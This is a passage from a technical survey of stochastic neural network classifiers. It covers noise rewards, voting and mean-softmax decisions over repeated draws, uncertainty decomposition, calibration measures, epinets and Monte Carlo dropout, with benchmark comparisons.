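The simplest remedy is to set the noise scale by hand, as Random Self-Ensemble does. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely reduced clean accuracy but did not improve robustness. A standard deviation of 0.07 improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also fixes the randomness by design. Its network picks activation functions at random during both training and use, so training cannot remove the randomness by shrinking a noise scale to zero.

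Other methods let training set the scale but add a reward for noise. In Learn2Perturb, by Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, the noise scale θ of each unit has a minimum value, and the training loss includes the term

−γ√θ / τ.

The slope of √θ becomes steeper as θ approaches zero, so the reward counters collapse most strongly when collapse is closest. The constant γ sets the size of the reward, which fades during training as τ grows. Jeddi and colleagues also used the ordinary loss to adjust the noise, which counteracts the reward. When they adjusted the noise using the reward alone, the clean accuracy of an 18-layer network fell from 85.3% to 82.5%.

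The reward can also be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, entropy is ln s plus a constant, which falls without limit as s approaches zero. *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) encourages highly variable activations, and *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) maximises the variance of each feature directly. Eustratiadis and colleagues describe their method as maximising the entropy of the learned noise, and they reward the logarithm of the noise variance in each class's score. Training could increase such rewards forever by enlarging the weights, so Eustratiadis and colleagues penalise large weights.

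Bayesian training penalises the distance between the learned distribution of each weight and a prior, a distribution chosen in advance. If the learned distribution has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the usual penalty is

½(s² + μ² − 1 − ln s²).

With μ = 0, the KL divergence from N(μ, s²) to a standard normal is zero at s = 1 and 4.1 at s = 0.01, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. It contains the same ln s term as the entropy reward. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) shows that an entropy reward on random weights corresponds to a uniform prior. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) instead learns priors over the activations. Its networks predicted better than standard ones, but their uncertainty estimates from sampling were mixed.

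When r is appended to the input, the penalty has to apply to the noise r produces. A zero-centred Gaussian prior on the entries of W_r would act like weight decay and speed up the collapse.

The table compares clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 18-layer networks. The first three rows, from Jeddi and colleagues, all use adversarial training, with or without noise. The last two, from Eustratiadis and colleagues, use only unaltered images.

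| What keeps the noise in use | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone (Parametric Noise Injection) | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Minimum scale and fading reward (Learn2Perturb) | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Prior on all weights (a Bayesian network) | 82.2% | 85.5% |
| Entropy reward | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Reward for noise variance in the class scores | 93.2% | 93.3% |

Most of the gap between the two groups comes from adversarial training. When Eustratiadis and colleagues added it to their own method, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.1%. Within each group, the rewards lowered clean accuracy by a point or less. The Bayesian network lost more, and on a small 20-layer design it reached only 65.8%, against 83.8% for adversarial training without noise. All of the Bayesian network's weights were random, so the loss may not be due to the prior itself.

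A small loss of accuracy can also be a sign that the noise has little effect on the answers. Rewarding variance inside the network does not require the draws to disagree about the label, because the network can enlarge its other activations until the noise rarely changes the predicted class. It can do the same when the noise scale is fixed. The networks of Eustratiadis and colleagues scored 93.2% on unaltered images both with a single draw and with the average of ten, as expected if the draws nearly always agreed.

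Rewarding noise in the weights can have a similar effect. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* finds that the weights spread most where the activations they multiply are smallest. Noise in those weights barely changes the output on the training data, but it can change the output a lot on an unusual input that makes those activations large.

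## How do repeated draws give a decision and a confidence?

A trained stochastic classifier can give different outputs for the same image, so a user who needs one label can run it T times with independent random inputs r₁, …, r_T. Each draw gives a set of softmax outputs, and the class with the highest output is that draw's label.

### Three decision rules

The user can decide from a single draw or combine all T draws in one of two ways. A majority vote returns the most common label, even if fewer than half of the draws chose it. Mean softmax returns the class with the highest average output, as the averaged classifier would.

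| Rule | Estimate for class c | Value after unlimited draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | none | none, since the label stays random | none |
| Majority vote | share of draws with label c | v, the probability that one draw gives label c | √(v(1 − v)/T) |
| Mean softmax | average output for c | the averaged classifier's output for c | s/√T |

Here s is the standard deviation of the softmax output across draws. A decision from a single draw is correct with probability equal to v for the correct class, but one draw is not enough to estimate v.

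Suppose the network labels an image "frog" in 83 of 100 draws. The vote share is 0.83, and its standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 0.038. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.76 to 0.90. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. With 400 draws and the same share, the interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.87.

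The interval covers only sampling error, which is how far 0.83 may be from the share that unlimited draws would give. That share is a property of the network, not the chance that the picture shows a frog. A badly trained network might label a toad "frog" in 83% of draws, and a million draws would narrow the interval without correcting the label. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, make the same distinction for Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on during prediction and averages several runs. Their estimates are unbiased for the network's mean and variance under dropout, but those quantities may be badly calibrated.

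The mean softmax output can differ from the vote share. In a two-class problem, suppose the output for "frog" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Its mean is 0.60, but "frog" wins 75% of the draws. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.012 for the mean and 0.043 for the vote share. The mean and the vote can also choose different labels, because the vote counts only which label wins each draw and ignores how large each output is. If 60% of draws give "frog" 0.55 and the rest give it 0.05, "frog" wins the vote, but its mean output is only 0.35.

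Some confidence measures use the spread of the outputs instead of their mean, and the spread is harder to estimate. Pim and Pryer give a formula for the error of the estimated variance. For roughly Gaussian outputs, it gives a relative standard error of √(2/(T − 1)), where T is the number of draws. This is 47% with 10 draws and 14% with 100.

### Amplification

Amplification means running an unreliable algorithm many times and taking the majority answer. In *Coin-Flipping Neural Networks* (2022), Sieradzki, Hodos and colleagues applied it to networks with a random component, which could be an extra random input, random weights, or a second network that generates weights from random numbers.

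Suppose there are two classes, and each draw labels a given image correctly with probability ½ + ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, then limits the majority's probability of error to

exp(−2ε²T).

If each draw is right two-thirds of the time, ε is 1/6, and the bound for 101 draws is 0.37%. The exact probability is about 0.03%. The number of draws needed grows as 1/ε², so if each draw is right only 52% of the time, reaching the same bound takes about 7,000 draws.

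The two-thirds must be the share of draws that give the right answer on the image in question. A collapsed network can be right in two-thirds of all draws by always being right on two-thirds of the images and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would not change any of its answers.

With two classes, voting lowers accuracy on images that most draws get wrong. If each draw is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 draws is right only about 2% of the time.

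Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, showed that if the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, adding another draw to the average never raises the expected loss. This is because the mean of K predictions equals the average of the K means obtained by leaving out one prediction at a time, so by convexity its loss is at most the average loss of those K means.

Classification error is not convex. Mattei and Garreau proved that, under some technical conditions, more draws eventually lower it on inputs that the averaged classifier gets right and raise it on inputs where the averaged classifier gives the correct class its lowest score. They illustrated this with a small dropout network that distinguished melanomas from benign growths in 443 test images. With more draws, cross-entropy fell steadily, but overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on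 the images that the averaged classifier got right and fell on the others.

A majority vote can tie when the number of draws is even. If each draw is right two-thirds of the time and a tie counts as an error, the vote is right 67% of the time with one draw, 44% with two and 74% with three. When there are two classes, an odd number of draws avoids ties.

### What two random neurons can do

With amplification, a very small network can represent a boundary that none of its draws could represent alone. Sieradzki and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a point x in d dimensions lies inside a ball of radius R around the origin. Each draw samples a vector u of d standard Gaussian numbers and a coin t, which is 1 with probability α above one half and 0 otherwise. If t = 1, the network outputs "outside" when u·x is greater than a constant b, and "inside" otherwise. If t = 0, it always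 outputs "outside". One neuron computes u·x − b − 1, and a second multiplies the result by t, adds 1 and takes the sign.

Since u·x is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to ‖x‖, the distance of the point from the origin, the network answers "outside" with probability

1 − αΦ(b/‖x‖),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. For positive b, this probability rises with distance, and b can be chosen so that it equals exactly one half on the surface of the ball. With α = 0.75, b is 0.43R. The probability of "outside" is then 0.40 for a point halfway to the surface and 0.56 for a point at twice the radius. Each draw makes a flat cut through space or no cut at all, but the majority over unlimited draws recovers the round boundary.

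A decision near the boundary takes many draws. Guaranteeing an error below 1% with Hoeffding's bound takes about 620 draws at twice the radius and 1.7 million at 1.01 times the radius.

Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved in 2016 that a deterministic two-layer network needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with d to approximate the ball well. The random network needs two neurons, and Sieradzki and colleagues show that its total computation, counting all the draws, grows only polynomially with d for the input distribution used in the 2016 proof. A deterministic network with three layers also avoids the exponential growth, so the random network's advantage is over deterministic networks with two layers.

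The construction depends on random weights that multiply x. An appended random input could bend the decision boundary only if nonlinear layers came after it, for the same reason that noise in the last layer cannot move a two-class boundary.

### Amplification on CIFAR

Sieradzki and colleagues also trained two kinds of random network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One was a 20-layer network with dropout. The other processed the image with a deterministic network and used a generator to produce random weights for the final layer. During training, they averaged softmax outputs over multiple draws before computing the loss, typically 25 draws for CIFAR-10 and 125 for CIFAR-100 with the generated weights. The table compares the accuracy with many draws to that of a deterministic counterpart.

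| Source of randomness | Dataset | Many draws | Deterministic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 50.9% |
| Generated final-layer weights | CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| Generated final-layer weights | CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 58.1% |

The nine-point gain on CIFAR-100 was over a weak baseline. A deterministic 20-layer network, trained in the same paper as a comparison for the generated weights, reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100, well above the dropout network even when it used all its draws. Heavy dropout probably lowered the accuracy of a network this size, and amplification recovered part of the loss.

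Randomness at the time of use apparently contributed little to the gains from generated weights. When Sieradzki and colleagues replaced the generated weights with their average, accuracy was 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 61.3% on CIFAR-100, at least as high as with sampling. The generator had learned to produce nearly constant weights, a form of the collapse described earlier. The gains also disappeared in the deepest networks, where the deterministic version did slightly better on both datasets.

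These 2022 experiments show that voting can improve a network whose predictions vary a lot from draw to draw, but they are not good evidence that a stochastic classifier is more accurate than the best deterministic one of similar size.

### Separating doubt from disagreement

A mean softmax output of 0.5 can arise because every draw is unsure, or because the draws are confident and contradict each other. Entropy can distinguish the two cases. For a set of class probabilities p, it is

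H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

which is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. Write p_t for the softmax outputs of draw t and p̄ for their mean. Then

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ H(p_t) + I.

The left side is the total, or predictive, entropy. The average on the right is the expected entropy, which measures the uncertainty within individual draws. The remainder I is the mutual information between the label and the random input, which measures disagreement among the draws. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each draw's probabilities and the mean probabilities. This divergence is a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard in several applications, including detecting inputs unlike the training data.

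If half the draws give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each draw has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. If every draw gives (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 1 bit, but the disagreement is zero.

With too few draws, the estimated disagreement is too low on average. A single draw always gives an estimate of zero. In the example where the disagreement is 0.53 bits, two draws land on the same side half the time and show no disagreement, so the average estimate is 0.27 bits. With ten draws, it is about 0.48 bits. Averaging over many images reduces the random error in the estimates but does not remove this bias.

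### When is disagreement epistemic?

Researchers often call the expected entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. They often call the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Whether these names are justified depends on what the random numbers represent, not on the formula alone.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used networks with both random weights and a random input. The random input represents unobserved influences on the outcome, so they count its effect as aleatoric uncertainty. They count only the variation due to the weights as epistemic, because more data would narrow the distribution of the weights. To separate the two, they average over the random input for each sample of the weights, then measure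 how much the predictions differ between weight samples. In a test on artificial data with uneven noise, this difference was highest where training points were scarce, whereas total entropy did not identify those regions.

Trinh, Kaski and Heinonen (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian neural networks by layer-wise input augmentation*, interpret random inputs in the opposite way. Their network multiplies the values entering each layer by random numbers, which is equivalent to having random weights. They fit the distribution of these numbers to the training data to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the range of values that the data leave plausible. They therefore treat the mutual information between the label and the random numbers as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

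Disagreement may thus count as epistemic if the draws represent different functions that fit the data, and if more data would bring them together. It counts as aleatoric if the network has learned to use r to reproduce real variation in outcomes, as in the weather model described earlier. An appended r with a fixed distribution may satisfy neither condition. If the designer sets the noise scale by hand, or a reward for noise keeps it high, even ten times more data may not reduce the disagreement. Similarly, *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) cites an earlier finding that the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout does not necessarily shrink as it should with more data unless training also adjusts the dropout rates. In such cases it is safer to write "disagreement" than "epistemic uncertainty" or "aleatoric uncertainty".

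Even with a proper Bayesian model, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fully reliable. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a two-class model that represents complete ignorance by giving equal weight to every probability between 0 and 1. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. A model that gives equal weight to just the probabilities 0 and 1 has the maximum of 1 bit, although it arguably reflects more knowledge. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

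Their experiments found problems with the aleatoric part too. As they increased the training set for CIFAR-10, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell, even though the images were no less ambiguous. In another test, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them shapes closer and closer to a square. With a set of separately trained networks, the estimated uncertainty rose roughly as expected, mainly in the aleatoric part. With a Gaussian approximation around a single network, most of the increase was in the epistemic part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests a narrower interpretation, in which mutual information estimates how much a model would learn from new data.

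None of this rules out disagreement as a practical warning of errors, which can be checked against labelled images whatever the disagreement is called.

### The cost of draws

Running the whole network T times takes T times as much computation, although a computer with enough memory can process many draws in parallel. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) warns that a hundredfold increase can be prohibitive for monitoring heart or brain signals.

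Adding r at a later layer reduces this cost, because the computer reruns only the layers after it. If the early layers account for a fraction a of the computation, T draws cost

a + T(1 − a)

full runs. For 100 draws, that is 50.5 runs if r enters halfway through the computation and 10.9 if it enters after 90%. *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification* (2020) uses this method with dropout near the output, and *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) does the same for text. *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications* (2021) also computes the repeated part for all draws as one batch, which shortens the wait for an answer.

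When the random input r is appended, part of the computation can also be reused across draws. The first layer that receives r computes W_h h + W_r r, and W_h h is the same for every draw. With 256 activations and 64 random numbers, each new draw needs only a fifth of that layer's multiplications. Dropout does not split as cleanly into fixed and random parts, but successive draws still share many active units. In a small example in *MC-CIM* (2021), reusing the shared work cut the multiplications for 100 draws to about 52% of the number needed without reuse.

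The number of draws needed depends on their purpose. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 runs with dropout and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, tried between 10 and 100 and looked for the number at which the average uncertainty estimates stopped changing much. An average over many images can stabilise with far fewer draws than the estimate for a single image, because random errors cancel out across images. For a decision about one patient, the standard error for that patient's image is therefore the more relevant check. The number of draws also matters under attack, because a decision based on many draws is more predictable than one based on a single draw.

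## Does disagreement between draws show when the classifier is likely to be wrong?

Disagreement between draws is a useful warning only if it is higher on the images the classifier gets wrong. Neither a random input nor ordinary training guarantees this. The amount of disagreement depends on the scale of the noise, which the designer may have set by hand, so it means little until someone compares it with actual errors.

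Disagreement between draws may add no information beyond the softmax output computed without noise. In the earlier two-class example, where last-layer noise had a standard deviation of 2, an image with a margin of 1 got the noiseless answer in 69% of draws, and its softmax output without noise was 0.73. For a margin of 3, the figures were 93% and 0.95. Both measures rise with the margin, so they rank any set of images in the same order, and disagreement cannot identify errors that the softmax output would miss.

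Noise in earlier layers can change the ranking but does not necessarily improve it. An image unlike the training data gets no more noise than any other, but it may produce unusually large activations and a margin of 6 for some wrong class. In the example above, 99.9% of draws would then agree. The training loss does not include such images, so training does not push the draws to differ on them. Draws can also disagree about familiar inputs if the network uses r to represent noise in the outcomes, as the networks of Depeweg and colleagues do.

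### Calibration and its tests

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, for example, it should label 80% correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n test images into M bins by confidence and compares accuracy with confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

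Here |Bₘ| is the number of images in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of them that the classifier gets right, and conf(Bₘ) is its average confidence in them. Suppose 100 images fall into two bins. The first has 60 images, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85. The second has 40, with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 77% of images and reports a confidence of 0.77 for every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore also report cross-entropy loss, often called log-loss, on test images.

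Temperature scaling can also improve an ordinary network's calibration without randomness. It divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax, and the designer chooses the constant using labelled images kept out of training. This changes the confidence but not the predicted label. A fair test of a stochastic classifier should therefore compare it with a temperature-scaled network as well as an unadjusted one.

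Calibration may not hold when the images change. Some tests use shifted data, such as CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain images corrupted at several levels of severity. Others use unfamiliar data, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has no correct label for them. The usual score for tests on unfamiliar data is AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC can also measure how well disagreement between draws separates right answers from wrong ones.

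### The epinet

The best-developed classifier with an appended random input is the epinet, which Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, designed to express epistemic uncertainty. It is a small network attached to an ordinary one, the base network. Its input consists of features φ(x) from the base network, usually the activations of the last hidden layer, together with a Gaussian random input r, which they call the epistemic index and write z. The class scores are

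f(x, r) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), r) + σᴾ(φ(x), r),

where μ(x) is the output of the base network, σᴸ is a trainable network and σᴾ is the prior network, whose random weights never change. During training, gradients from the epinet stop at φ(x), so the noise does not alter the features.

The random input enters the trainable part twice. A small network g receives φ(x) and r and produces a matrix with one row per random number and one column per class. Multiplying this matrix by r gives the scores:

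σᴸ(φ, r) = g([φ; r])ᵀ r.

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, r had 30 numbers and g had one hidden layer of 50 units. The prior network combined a random network of the same form as g with 30 small random convolutional networks that took the image itself as input. Each number in r set the weight of one of these convolutional networks.

The training loss for each draw is the ordinary one,

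−ln softmax(f(xᵢ, r))_yᵢ + λ‖θ‖²,

where the second term penalises large weights θ. This objective normally favours collapse, and the epinet puts that tendency to use. On the training images, the trainable part can lower the loss by cancelling the variation that the prior network adds, which makes the draws agree. On images far from the training data, it has had no such training, so the variation may remain. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same effect to make an agent's predictions cautious where its recorded experience is thin.

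The fixed prior was originally added to ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave each member its own random, untrainable network and trained the member so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fit the data. They proved that this produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise, if training also adds suitable noise to the data.

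Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of two inputs, each weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and measurement noise has standard deviation 1. After 99 measurements at the point (1, 0), the correct spread of the prediction, its posterior standard deviation, is 0.1 at that point and still 1 at (0, 1), where there are no data. Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that a linear epinet approaches this posterior as the number of random inputs grows, provided that training shifts each measured value by an amount that depends on r. Without these shifts, their formulas give a spread of 0.01 at (1, 0), which is ten times too small. The ImageNet experiments did not perturb the labels this way, because identical images in such benchmarks almost always have the same label.

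The theorem does not cover deep networks, where the trainable part may cancel the prior on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, especially if the two have similar features. The designer must also choose the scale of the prior network. In tests on synthetic problems, the epinet did worse when the scale was too small or too large, and on ImageNet its performance fell quickly when the scale became too large.

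### Why judge several predictions at once?

Osband and colleagues evaluate the epinet mainly on joint predictions, which assign probabilities to combinations of several labels. Suppose a network gives "rabbit" and "duck" 0.5 each for an ambiguous drawing. People may be divided about the drawing, or the network may have had too little data to learn what everyone calls it. A joint prediction of two people's answers distinguishes these cases. If people are divided, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. If everyone agrees but the network has not learned which label they use, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" have probability 0.5 each.

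A stochastic classifier predicts the labels of τ inputs jointly by using the same draw for all of them:

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_r[ softmax(f(x₁, r))_y₁ × … × softmax(f(x_τ, r))_y_τ ].

The joint log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct combination of answers. Two classifiers can both give "rabbit" a probability of 0.5 for a single answer and still have different joint log-losses. If ten people all answer "rabbit", a classifier whose draws all give 0.5 has a joint log-loss of 10 ln 2, or 6.9, while one with half its draws certain of "rabbit" and half certain of "duck" has a loss of only ln 2, or 0.69.

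Joint predictions matter when an agent has to decide what to try. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions. All but one of them give a reward of 0 or 1 at random each time. The other always gives the same reward, but the agent does not know whether it is 0 or 1. Every action has an expected reward of 0.5 on the next try, but only the one with the fixed reward is worth investigating, because one try reveals all its future rewards. An agent needs to predict at least two rewards jointly to notice this. In the paper's experiments, agents whose networks made better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions.

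A general bound underlies this result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most √(2D), where D is the expected amount by which the joint log-loss exceeds that of the ideal prediction. Good predictions for one input at a time do not guarantee this.

However, a network could do well on the image tests of joint prediction without detecting where data are scarce. Labels of randomly chosen images are nearly independent, so a useful test would need very large batches. Osband and colleagues instead repeat two images to fill a batch of ten. For each image, a network could use r to sample one label from its ordinary softmax output, then give that label a probability near 1 for every copy. In the rabbit example, this would reduce the loss from 6.9 to 0.69.

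Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier might exploit the repetition of images in the test. They found the same pattern when they repeated the ImageNet test with randomly cropped and flipped copies, but a classifier could exploit those too. Sharpening the epinet's scores after training, which makes each draw more certain, also improved the joint log-loss more than the single-image measures. A good joint log-loss on repeated images is therefore only weak evidence that disagreement between draws marks unfamiliar images.

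### The epinet against large ensembles

The main ImageNet experiment compared epinets with ensembles of up to 100 separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Each epinet used a single pretrained base network with frozen weights. It achieved a much better joint log-loss than the 100-member ensemble, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members. Training the epinet took 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the base network.

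Osband and colleagues used 1,000 draws for each prediction. The base network had to run only once per image, and the 1,000 runs of the epinet took less than half as much computation as the network as a whole. Even a few draws improved the joint log-loss over that of the base network, and the loss was still improving beyond 1,000 draws.

The advantage disappeared when predictions were scored one image at a time. The epinet left classification error and ordinary log-loss almost unchanged on ImageNet, and it had no advantage on these measures on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On synthetic two-class problems, all the methods, including an ordinary network, performed similarly on single predictions after tuning. The epinet's averaged output was therefore no better as a confidence estimate than the plain softmax. Disagreement between its draws might still identify errors that the softmax misses, but these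 experiments did not measure how well disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is older and simpler. Its random input is the pattern of units that dropout switches off. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that ordinary dropout training already performs approximate Bayesian inference, so the spread of the outputs estimates the model's uncertainty without extra training. The paper's appendix proves that a network of any depth with dropout before every layer of weights approximates a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution over functions. In their experiments, the method considerably improved predictive log-likelihood over earlier methods.

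Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer object that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that, with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Duplication does not change the average loss, so the same weights remain optimal.

Consider a model with a single weight w that outputs w in half the draws and 0 in the other half. If every measurement equals 4, the squared error is lowest at w = 4. The outputs are then 4 and 0, and their standard deviation is 2 whether there is one measurement or a million, whereas a Bayesian model would become more certain with every measurement.

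Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer call their own lemma somewhat contrived. Real datasets grow through new examples, not copies, and new examples can change the weights and therefore the spread. Supporters of dropout can also reply that the dropout rate may be learned from the data, so that it falls as evidence accumulates. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it converges or how close it is to exact Bayesian inference. The reply also does not apply to the many networks that use a fixed rate.

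### Comparisons on images

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on a vision transformer, an image network of the same general type as a language model. LoRA adapts a pretrained network by freezing its weights and training small additions to them. The ensembles had 16 members. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, with the AUROC for telling its images from those of CIFAR-10 and from images of house numbers.

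| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1% | 0.055 | 1.138 | 56.6% | 52.3% |
| Epinet | 79.7% | 0.128 | 1.016 | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 80.0% | 85.9% |
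| Ensemble with LoRA | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 82.1% | 89.9% |

The epinet came within 0.1 points of the ensemble's accuracy, but its calibration was only slightly better than the single network's. Dropout improved calibration a lot on familiar images but did little better than guessing at recognising unfamiliar ones, so good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee that a method can recognise unfamiliar ones. Dropout's AUROC also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of more than 10 points.

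The AUROC scores use the highest averaged softmax output as the confidence, so these figures do not test disagreement directly. In the original design, Osband and colleagues attached one epinet to a frozen base network and drew from it 1,000 times. Mühlematter and colleagues instead trained the base network together with 16 separate epinets, each with its own prior network. Averaging 16 epinets or training the base network jointly may explain why accuracy rose in their experiments but not in the original ones.

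The single network with LoRA, which is deterministic, had the lowest ECE of all. It was also better calibrated than dropout and the ordinary ensemble on two harder datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, its ECE was 0.085, compared with 0.099 for dropout and 0.105 for the ensemble, although the ensemble was 2.6 points more accurate. On photographs of 5,089 species, its ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.206 for dropout and 0.199 for the ensemble. So how a network is adapted to its task can affect calibration more than sampling does.

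Averaging several LoRA networks raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.014 to 0.035. The averaged network was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which improves calibration when a network is overconfident but worsens it when the network is underconfident. Temperature scaling corrected the problem almost completely.

### Does the spread follow the data?

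Regression gives a clearer test of the spread, because the spread can be compared with the size of the error. In *E-PINNs*, Nair, Jacob and colleagues (2025) attached epinets to physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations. They drew a band of two standard deviations on either side of the average prediction. Ideally the band is narrow but contains the true value about 95% of the time. The table gives the band's average width for two equations, with the share of true values inside it in brackets. The Bayesian network sampled all its weights from an approximate posterior.

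| Equation and measurement noise | Bayesian network | Epinet | Dropout, 2% of units | Dropout, 5% of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 0.01 | 0.81 (100%) | 0.47 (91%) | 0.64 (100%) | 1.47 (100%) |
| Poisson, 0.1 | 1.52 (100%) | 0.72 (100%) | 0.59 (88%) | 1.36 (100%) |
| Nonlinear Poisson, 0.01 | 0.78 (100%) | 0.38 (100%) | 0.93 (100%) | 1.16 (100%) |
| Nonlinear Poisson, 0.1 | 0.17 (54%) | 0.73 (100%) | 0.56 (100%) | 1.27 (100%) |

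The epinet's bands widened when the measurements became noisier, as they should. The dropout bands stayed about the same or narrowed, but they widened whenever the designers raised the dropout rate. In a simpler task, raising the rate from 5% to 20% increased the width from 1.61 to 3.50, while more measurement noise slightly reduced it.

On the nonlinear equation with more noise, dropout at 2% did better than the epinet, giving narrower bands that still contained every true value. Both methods ran about five to seven times as fast as the Bayesian network.

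The epinet's spread also depended on its own size, not only on the data. On another equation, the width fell from 0.33 to 0.26 as the number of training points rose from 20 to 100, but it was 0.28 with 500 points. Part of the remaining width may come from measurement noise, which more points do not remove. With the number of training points fixed, increasing the epinet's hidden layers from 4 to 16 units each reduced the width from 0.42 to 0.26, so some of the spread from a very small epinet comes from its limited capacity rather than a lack of data.

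### Tests on language models

Work on language models mostly uses disagreement to choose training data. In the largest recent test, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on choices between pairs of responses. A second model, the reward model, predicted which response a person would prefer. It had several small output networks on top of a shared language model, and their disagreement guided which responses were compared. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a standard one that used 200,000.

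The tenfold saving was not due to the uncertainty estimates alone, because Asghari and colleagues also updated both models continuously and changed the training signal to keep performance from collapsing. Another model simulated the human choices. The output networks formed a small ensemble, so drawing a random input meant picking one member.

Other results support the same conclusion. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study that used an epistemic neural network to select uncertain examples for fine-tuning and needed half as much data to reach the same performance. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) adds an epinet to the language model BERT for a similar purpose. Both uses require disagreement to identify informative examples, which is different from identifying wrong answers.

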